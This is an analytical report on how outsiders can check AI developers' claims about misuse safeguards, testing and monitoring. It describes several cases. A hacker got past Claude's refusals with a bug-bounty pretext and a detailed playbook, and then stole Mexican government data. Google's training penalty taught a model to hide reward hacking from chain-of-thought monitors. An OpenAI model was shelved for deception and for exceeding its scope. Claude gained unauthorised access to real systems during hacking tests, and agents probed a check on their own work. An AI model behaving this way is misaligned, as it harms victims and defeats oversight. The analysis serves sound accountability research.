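In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline. The Wall Street Journal may have supplied one in the spring, when it reported that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a summary in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to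 report them*.

If both figures are right, OpenAI is now making referrals at a rate of more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the old rate. The number of dangerous ChatGPT users is unlikely to have grown that much, so most of the increase must come from the company's decisions about whom to report. In earlier years, therefore, OpenAI probably handled many cases privately that it would now take to the police.

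### Misuse that outsiders found first

On the same day as OpenAI's February threat report, an Israeli security start-up called Gambit Security published a case that wasn't in it. Claims Journal (2026) reported Gambit's finding that a hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, and had stolen 150 gigabytes of data. The haul included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. (Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.)

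Gambit found the case because the hacker had carelessly left material publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude. Its researchers came across it while looking for traces of recent attacks. The hacker had claimed to be looking for security flaws in exchange for a legitimate reward. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, pointing out that honest testers don't need to hide what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which worked. According to Gambit, Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks.

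Anthropic confirmed the core of Gambit's claims. A representative said the company had investigated them, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and that the hacker had gotten past Claude's guardrails. This is strong evidence, since Anthropic had no reason to admit it if it weren't true.

Graham testified in December 2025 that Anthropic had detected the GTG-1002 campaign within two weeks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) dates the Mexican break-ins from late that month to mid-February. Both accounts can be true, but anyone who had heard only Graham's would have overestimated how quickly Anthropic detects misuse. Anthropic may have spotted the Mexican hacker before Gambit got in touch, but its statement doesn't suggest that it did.

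OpenAI's version conflicts with Gambit's. Gambit found that when Claude had problems, the hacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks and which credentials would open which systems. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, drawing on Gambit's work, names OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as one of the two tools used in the breaches. OpenAI replied that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused, and that it had banned the accounts. Perhaps ChatGPT refused the openly criminal requests and answered the ones that looked like ordinary network administration. OpenAI's statement would then be accurate about the requests it had identified but omit most of the help ChatGPT gave.

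Gambit deserves some scepticism too. It published its research alongside the news that it had raised $61 million, and a spectacular discovery helps a new security company attract attention. Mexico's electoral institute, which was on Gambit's list of victims, said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems. Victims have their own reasons to deny a breach, but Anthropic's confirmation is better evidence that Claude was misused than that the listed agencies were breached.

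Outsiders brought other cases to light. In February, Amazon's researchers described a small group that had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. Florida state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting information about where and when he would find the most victims, according to Martin (2026) in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

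Cases like these could provide a rough estimate of the detection rate. If outsiders found 20 cases, and the developer had already banned the people behind 5 of them, we might guess that it catches about a quarter of such misuse. That guess would probably be too high, because attackers careless enough for outsiders to find are likely to be easier for the developer to catch too. The developer would also have to disclose, for each case, whether it had acted before the outsider contacted it. OpenAI said it had identified the Mexican hacker's attempts, but did not say when.

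### What security companies leave out

Security companies were publishing reports on hackers long before AI developers were, and researchers have studied which attacks those companies ignore. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected all the public reports they could find on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They recorded who the victims were and which government, if any, each report blamed. They expected the commercial reports to neglect civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists.

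Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. When commercial firms attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88 percent of the time. The independent centres also reported attacks by governments such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, which were missing from the commercial reports.

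The 13 percent doesn't prove much on its own, because nobody knows what the right percentage would have been. The firms' reports on APT28, a hacking group that the United States has tied to Russian military intelligence, are better evidence. Two investigations had counted the targets of the group's email campaigns, and civil society made up 21 percent in one and 36 percent in the other. At those rates, most reports on the group ought to mention civil society at least in passing, but only 15 of 57 did. Some of the other reports may have been about campaigns with different targets, but that's unlikely to explain so large a gap.

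In another example, a firm's report on a different group listed its targets as government, healthcare, transport and technology. The report's technical indicators included a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name, but the firm didn't discuss what that implied about the victims.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the gaps in security firms' public reports to the firms' business model. The firms publish free reports largely to attract customers for paid ones, so they favour new techniques, notorious attackers and victims who might buy protection. A researcher at one firm told them that to get into a public report an attack "needs to be something unique". Activists rarely have the money to become customers, and crude methods often work against them, so public reports tend to leave out attacks on them.

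The pattern in the study fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, as its authors acknowledge. They formally interviewed only one industry researcher. Their comparison group is also biased by design, because the independent centres set out to study attacks on civil society. Deibert directs the best known of these centres, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

The specific finding about civil society probably doesn't apply to AI developers. A security firm mostly sees attacks on its customers, whereas an AI developer sees what the attackers type, whoever the victims are. The longest case in OpenAI's February report is about a Chinese effort to silence dissidents, the sort of attack that commercial firms neglected.

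AI developers seem to share security firms' preference for novel cases and famous adversaries. Anthropic's stated rule, "most notable and novel", is close to what the industry researcher described, and its September report opens with Russian spies. AI developers probably leave out a larger number of embarrassing cases than security firms do, because their own products helped the attackers. The study doesn't show how many more, because it ended before AI developers began publishing threat reports.

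### Riskier attackers, or better detection?

Missing cases can also create the appearance of a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This analysis is far more useful than a handful of striking stories, and it includes plenty of routine misuse. For example, two thirds of the users wanted help writing malware.

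Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic concluded that more people were using AI for attacks and that they were moving towards the most dangerous activities.

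But the 832 were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because they had enough detail to classify the techniques. To be included, a user had to misuse Claude, attract Anthropic's attention, lose the account, and leave a detailed enough record. If any of those steps changed during the year in a way that affected riskier users more than others, the percentage would have changed even if the attackers hadn't.

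We can calculate how large that change would have to be. It's easiest to use odds, meaning the number of riskier accounts for each less risky one:

odds in the data = real odds × (chance that a riskier account gets into the data ÷ chance that a less risky one does)

The odds in the data were 33 ÷ 67 = 0.49 in the first half-year and 56 ÷ 44 = 1.27 in the second. Dividing 1.27 by 0.49 gives 2.6. So if the real mix of attackers stayed the same, riskier ones must have become about 2.6 times as likely to get into the data, relative to the others. (Anthropic's more precise percentages, 33.5 and 56.1, give 2.5.)

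Suppose that 1,000 people misused Claude for hacking in each half-year, and 330 of them were riskier than the rest. In the first half, Anthropic caught and documented 10 percent of each group, which gives 33 riskier accounts and 67 others. In the second half, it still caught 10 percent of the less risky users but 26 percent of the riskier ones, which gives 86 riskier accounts and 67 others. The riskier share of documented accounts rises from 33 to 56 percent, although the attackers are no more dangerous than before.

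The share of serious attackers among those caught could rise just as much without Anthropic getting better at catching them. This would happen if it still caught 10 percent of serious attackers but its catch rate for petty ones fell to about 4 percent, perhaps because investigators had more important work to do.

The shift could also be partly real and partly due to a change in detection. The table shows what each possible real share in the second half-year would imply, assuming the first half-year's accounts matched the real mix.

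| Real share of riskier attackers in the second half-year | Change in their relative chance of getting into the data |
|---|---|
| 33% (no change) | 2.6 times |
| 40% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 56% | None |
| 65% | 0.7 times |

As the last row shows, the real increase could instead have been larger than Anthropic reported, if the most dangerous attackers learned to hide better.

Several smaller changes could together produce a factor of 2.6 in half a year. If riskier users became 1.4 times as likely to attract attention, 1.4 times as likely to lose their accounts once noticed, and 1.4 times as likely to leave a detailed record, the combined factor would be 2.7. Anthropic acknowledged that improved detection "may have contributed", but didn't estimate by how much.

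Its main argument that the change was real is that users were asking for different things. Requests involving account discovery, which usually means that an attacker is already inside a network, rose by 8.9 percent, and those involving automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Requests to develop tools fell by 12 percent. But these figures come from the same 832 accounts, so better detection of people who had already broken in would also have produced them. The shifts are also small compared with the jump in risk ratings. Part of that jump could come from the scoring, if many accounts were just below the line between low and medium risk and a small rise in scores moved them over it.

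The Mexican case and Amazon's firewall case are more helpful because neither depended on Anthropic's detection systems. Both involved people using AI in live break-ins, as Anthropic says more attackers now do. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they make it more likely that some of the increase was real. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of it was real, and Anthropic may not know either.

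The next comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the analysis to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk users. That is a sensible change, but it should push the share of riskier accounts up again next year, whether or not attackers become more dangerous.

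## What evidence stands behind a claim that a safeguard works?

If Anthropic later reports that its updated classifiers catch more dangerous users, it will probably cite tests as well as bans. A developer that sends its own model 1,000 harmful requests can measure what share got through, which it can't do for requests from the public. But the developer also chooses which requests to send, what counts as a failure and which results to publish.

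### From a harm to a percentage

Suppose a developer reports that a new filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with hacking. Before relying on that number, a reader needs to know what the developer counted as harmful. "Help with hacking" could mean working attack code or an explanation found in any textbook, and a filter might block one and miss the other. The test requests should also resemble what real attackers type when they seek that kind of help.

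A developer who claims that a new filter works should compare it with the old one. If the old filter blocked nearly as many harmful requests, the new one has added little. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, because a filter that blocks everything would stop 100 percent of harmful requests. The size of the test matters too. A filter that stops all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent.

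Finally, there has to be some reason to expect the same result in real use, where attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A filter that blocks 99 percent of requests would have a 37 percent chance of blocking all 100 requests from one person if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and some requests will fail however often people repeat them. A developer might also ban the attacker after the tenth try. Readers can't learn from a per-request percentage which of these effects is largest.

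A safeguard claim needs a defined harm, a test that represents it, a comparison, a result, and a reason to expect the same result outside the test. Developers are usually best at publishing the result. They tend to fall short in explaining what the test represents and why it should predict what happens in real use.

### What three model reports left out

The most systematic check of such reporting covers tests of what models can do rather than of safeguards. The two are closely related, because a developer that can show its model is unable to help make a weapon has less need to show that its filters work.

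Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped write. They looked only at sets of questions that measure knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

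STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They ask:

- what threat a test is relevant to
- how the developer built and graded it
- how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*
- how the model scored, and with what uncertainty
- how human experts or some other comparison scored
- how the developer interpreted the results, including what would have changed its mind

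Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Only one researcher initially assessed Google's report.

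OpenAI's best-reported test at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, 16 of the 23 were at least partially met, eight of them fully. So each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

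None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan something difficult.

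Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. This looked like no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required every correct answer. There o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. (SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.)

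Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes that comparison favor the model. Even so, readers told that Gemini is "better than our last model" would get a quite different impression from readers told that it is "about as good as an expert".

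The findings cover three reports from one season. All three predate the standard, so no company was breaking a promise. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time, but they chose three of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies published too little to compare.

### Results that don't reach the conclusion

A developer could satisfy most of STREAM and still draw a conclusion its results don't support. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website tracking what AI companies do about safety, made this complaint about the same generation of models in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025).

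OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats but couldn't yet do so, and it cited four tests as evidence. It considered o3 close to the maximum score on one test, and o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results, if anything, suggested that o3 *was* dangerous. OpenAI might have had good reasons to think otherwise, since doing well on questions about laboratory work isn't the same as guiding a beginner through it. But it didn't give those reasons or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

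He found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that its smaller model, Sonnet 4, didn't need the same strong safeguards. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was weaker, but both could still be dangerous. On one group of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than a predecessor that had already passed two out of three.

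Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models because their tests fail to draw out the models' full abilities. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once it counted several attempts instead of one. Weak effort by testers makes a model look safer in a capability test, and weak attackers would do the same in a safeguard test.

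He admitted cherry-picking these examples because the companies didn't publish enough for a systematic analysis. The examples show how large the error can be, but not how large it usually is. He also thought Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, even though its tests hadn't established this. METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic that one risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it.

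Some of the largest developers have since expanded their reports. In 2025 Google's published evidence on biological and chemical risk was six multiple-choice tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model detected that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. It treats the coverage of misuse safeguards separately from their resistance to deliberate attack. This is useful because a filter can recognise every ordinary harmful request and still fail against someone trying to beat it.

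Progress elsewhere is less consistent. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models that anyone can download and run. Almost all had some documentation, and 75 percent had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", and described no tests or failures, so readers had no results to evaluate. More popular models weren't better documented.

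### A 65 percent reduction in what?

OpenAI gave far more evidence than that for its best-known safeguard claim of 2025. On 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it announced that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. The post covered conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or similar emergencies, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which users seemed too emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

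OpenAI defined what counted as a failure by writing guides to good and bad responses, with help from more than 170 clinicians in a network it had set up. Some of these clinicians then graded more than 1,800 responses from different models, while automated graders handled larger test sets. Involving clinicians was much better than leaving the definitions to engineers, but OpenAI still recruited the graders, chose the conversations and decided what to report.

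OpenAI also disclosed that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Good clinicians can disagree about how to answer someone in crisis, so a different panel might have produced noticeably different numbers.

The headline range was one of three sets of results:

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in failures in real use after the update | Fall in failures according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Acceptable responses in OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update |
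|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

In the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. So OpenAI could have described the updated model's improvement as 39, 65 or 89 percent. The figures are compatible because they come from different conversations, graders and earlier models. The clinicians' figures, the only ones based on people judging the responses directly, are the smallest in every row.

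The automated test used conversations that OpenAI had chosen for being hard. If OpenAI chose some of them because the earlier model had failed on them, part of the improvement could be due to chance. For example, a model that handles each of 100 conversations badly half the time, at random, will get about 50 wrong. If the same model is run again on those 50, it will get about 25 right, so its failures will appear to have halved although the model hasn't changed. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the jump from 27 to 92 percent, but it could explain some of it.

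The estimate for real use avoids this problem and is the most relevant of the three, but it's a reduction from a starting rate that OpenAI didn't give. If 10 percent of responses in these conversations used to fall short, a 65 percent reduction leaves 3.5 percent. If 40 percent did, it leaves 14 percent, which is worse than the starting rate in the first case.

The difference matters because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

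OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT responded as the clinicians thought it should. That's a sensible measure, and the clinicians' advice is a reason to expect the responses to help, but the figures don't show how many users were better off.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, responded the next day in The New York Times with *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had said that the company had mitigated serious mental health problems and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, including by allowing erotica for adults. Adler asked the company to prove that it had mitigated the problems. He welcomed the new figures on how many users showed signs of distress but objected that OpenAI hadn't compared them with those from earlier months. He wanted it to publish such figures on a regular schedule, as other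 technology companies do with their transparency reports.

Adler was right to ask for a schedule, because a company that reports every quarter can't publish only the quarters with good results. But the number of distressed users isn't a very good measure of a safeguard. It could rise because ChatGPT was making people worse, or because more people who were already struggling had started using it. Failure rates, reported regularly and with the same definition of failure each time, would be more informative.

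With GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI added tests on mental health and emotional reliance to the standard set it publishes for new models. This makes it harder to drop the subject quietly when a model does badly. But the results are scores on difficult test conversations, not rates in real use. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a "community safety report" from 30 October 2026. That day, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 200 police referrals, which counts actions the company took about users and doesn't measure how well ChatGPT answers people in distress.

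### A measure that improved while the problem grew

Better numbers can also accompany a worse problem, and Google has published an unusually clear example.

Models in training sometimes learn to get a high score by exploiting how their work is graded instead of doing the task properly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and they often mention there that they're taking a shortcut. As a safeguard, developers can have people or software check the reasoning for signs of trouble.

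In a small training run that wasn't part of any model it released, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61 percent during training, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring the reasoning for those words would have concluded that hacking was declining fast.

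But Google also looked at the solutions themselves and found that features associated with reward hacking had become 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

We can estimate what this means for the number of shortcuts, if we assume that they became 26 percent more common too:

| | Start of training | End of training |
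|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, silent shortcuts quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent drop was in how often the words appeared, so the model probably also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut.

Google also had a comparison, a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. It's weaker evidence about the 26 percent, since models may well learn more shortcuts during training whether or not their reasoning is penalised. The experiments were also small, so the exact percentages might not hold for a large model.

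*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an embarrassing accident in a run that never reached users, and uses it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google deserves credit for disclosing the accident, since it could have left it out and few outsiders would have known to ask.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for several accidents like Google's ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Redwood Research added that Anthropic's argument for the safety of its models didn't depend much on reading their reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. So when a developer reports that its monitors found little wrong in a model's reasoning, readers also need to know whether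 training taught the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of that reasoning.

Good results on existing tests don't rule out a weakness that nobody has thought to test for. Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that could make monitoring less reliable. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

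### The model that failed

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

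These tests concern how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, but testing before release is a safeguard too. OpenAI's decision to cancel a flagship model a few weeks before launch is some of the best public evidence that a developer's own tests can affect its decisions. A company that tested only for show would be unlikely to do that. If OpenAI's tests never stopped anything, we would learn very little from a pass.

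Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The evidence has a similar problem, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold, graded the model and reported the result. Its account is believable in this case because the result went against its commercial interest, but a favourable result from the same process would lack that reassurance.

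The news coverage of the decision gives no scores or pass mark, so although "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, readers can't tell how near. If the bar is to do no worse than the previous model, it will prevent a decline but won't ensure that either model is safe. If OpenAI set an absolute standard before it saw the results, the failure is more impressive. OpenAI's announcement also followed a Wall Street Journal report earlier the same day, so it's unclear how much the company would have disclosed on its own.

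One model's failure also doesn't show how many bad models the tests would miss. The tests would occasionally lead to a cancelled release whether they caught nine out of ten deceptive models or only two. The miss rate is harder to judge for deception than for most faults, because a model that is good at deceiving people may also be good at behaving well in a test. OpenAI may have caught Astra partly because the model wasn't very good at hiding what it did.

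Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove every risk either, since staff may still use it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Outsiders can experiment with a model once it's on sale, but they can't repeat the two tests that Astra failed unless OpenAI gives them access to a model it decided not to release.

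## Who checks these claims now, and what have they found?

A few outsiders see material that the public can't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has used unpublished material to review several of Anthropic's safety claims, and it has investigated an incident at OpenAI. Its reviews mostly concern *misalignment*, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, rather than misuse by criminals or spies. But the companies make much the same claim about both, that the danger is small and that they would notice if it weren't.

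### Right answer, weak argument

Anthropic publishes long documents in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases the case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of all 186 pages.

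Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

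They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The risk may not stay low, because AI models keep getting more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A rating of "low" is weak evidence of low risk if the methods would have produced it either way.

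METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

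Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a survey that small, and readers of the published summary would have had little chance of spotting the problem. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published its original review as well as an updated one. Otherwise readers might have seen only a corrected report and a milder review.

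### What the public version left out

After reading examples that appeared only in Anthropic's internal report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most useful finding in the October review, because outsiders rarely get to compare what a developer published with what it held back.

One such case shows that leaving things out can change a careful reader's conclusion in the company's favour, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the effect usually is. METR didn't publish the examples, so readers can't judge how much weaker the monitoring looked in this case.

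It doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone either. Examples of what a monitor missed are useful to people trying to evade it, so a company that redacts purely for security will tend to remove failures and leave successes. Suppose a company's monitor caught the problem in 10 of 20 examples. If the company withholds six of the failures and one of the successes, the public sees nine successes and four failures. The monitor then appears to work 69 percent of the time, although the true figure is 50 percent.

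The same August report offers a second comparison, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

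METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, as Anthropic had said, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

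In both comparisons, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. These are only two cases from one report, and reviewers are more likely to mention private evidence if it changed their minds. Still, a reader who has only the public version of a risk report should probably assume the full version is a little less reassuring.

Outsiders are least able to check the result of METR's closest look at Anthropic. Between August and the end of October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

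According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

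METR could publish everything it wrote in October, when it had seen only one document, but much less of what mattered in November, when it had seen far more. Deeper access lets an evaluator reach a better-informed conclusion, but readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator has less reason than the company to want a good result.

### What the inspections turned up

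An outside review can also expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic had found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that they contained a fourth incident, from January. No list of METR's findings includes this discovery, but Anthropic might not have made it if it hadn't had to prepare records for METR.

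Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and identified only the same four incidents as serious. Unlike the threat reports, this result comes with the total number of transcripts searched. But finding four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is weak evidence that the search would find unfamiliar ones. A better test would be to plant fake incidents among the transcripts without telling the people running the search.

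Outsiders have also tested the companies' monitoring by trying to evade it, and METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent systems. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to METR's testers or the companies, which suggests that in-house testing hadn't been thorough enough. The exercises covered only agents working inside the companies, so they don't show how well the companies monitor their customers.

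Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a problem without relying on any company's transcripts. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this finding on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the result is evidence about the model's behaviour, not about whether those safeguards work.

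Companies sometimes catch their own mistakes late. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its *classifiers*, the software that flags or blocks dangerous requests. ai.rud.is pointed out that the disclosure led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anything Anthropic wrote about those classifiers during the eleven months could have been wrong, even if Anthropic believed it.

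### Who sets the terms

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer shows how much of a review the parties can settle in advance. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they had agreed to answer seven questions, took no payment, and let OpenAI redact their report. They wrote that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, and concluded that the agents had been trying to learn about a check on their work, one that OpenAI never ran.

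Both companies announced more lasting arrangements in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff have it. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

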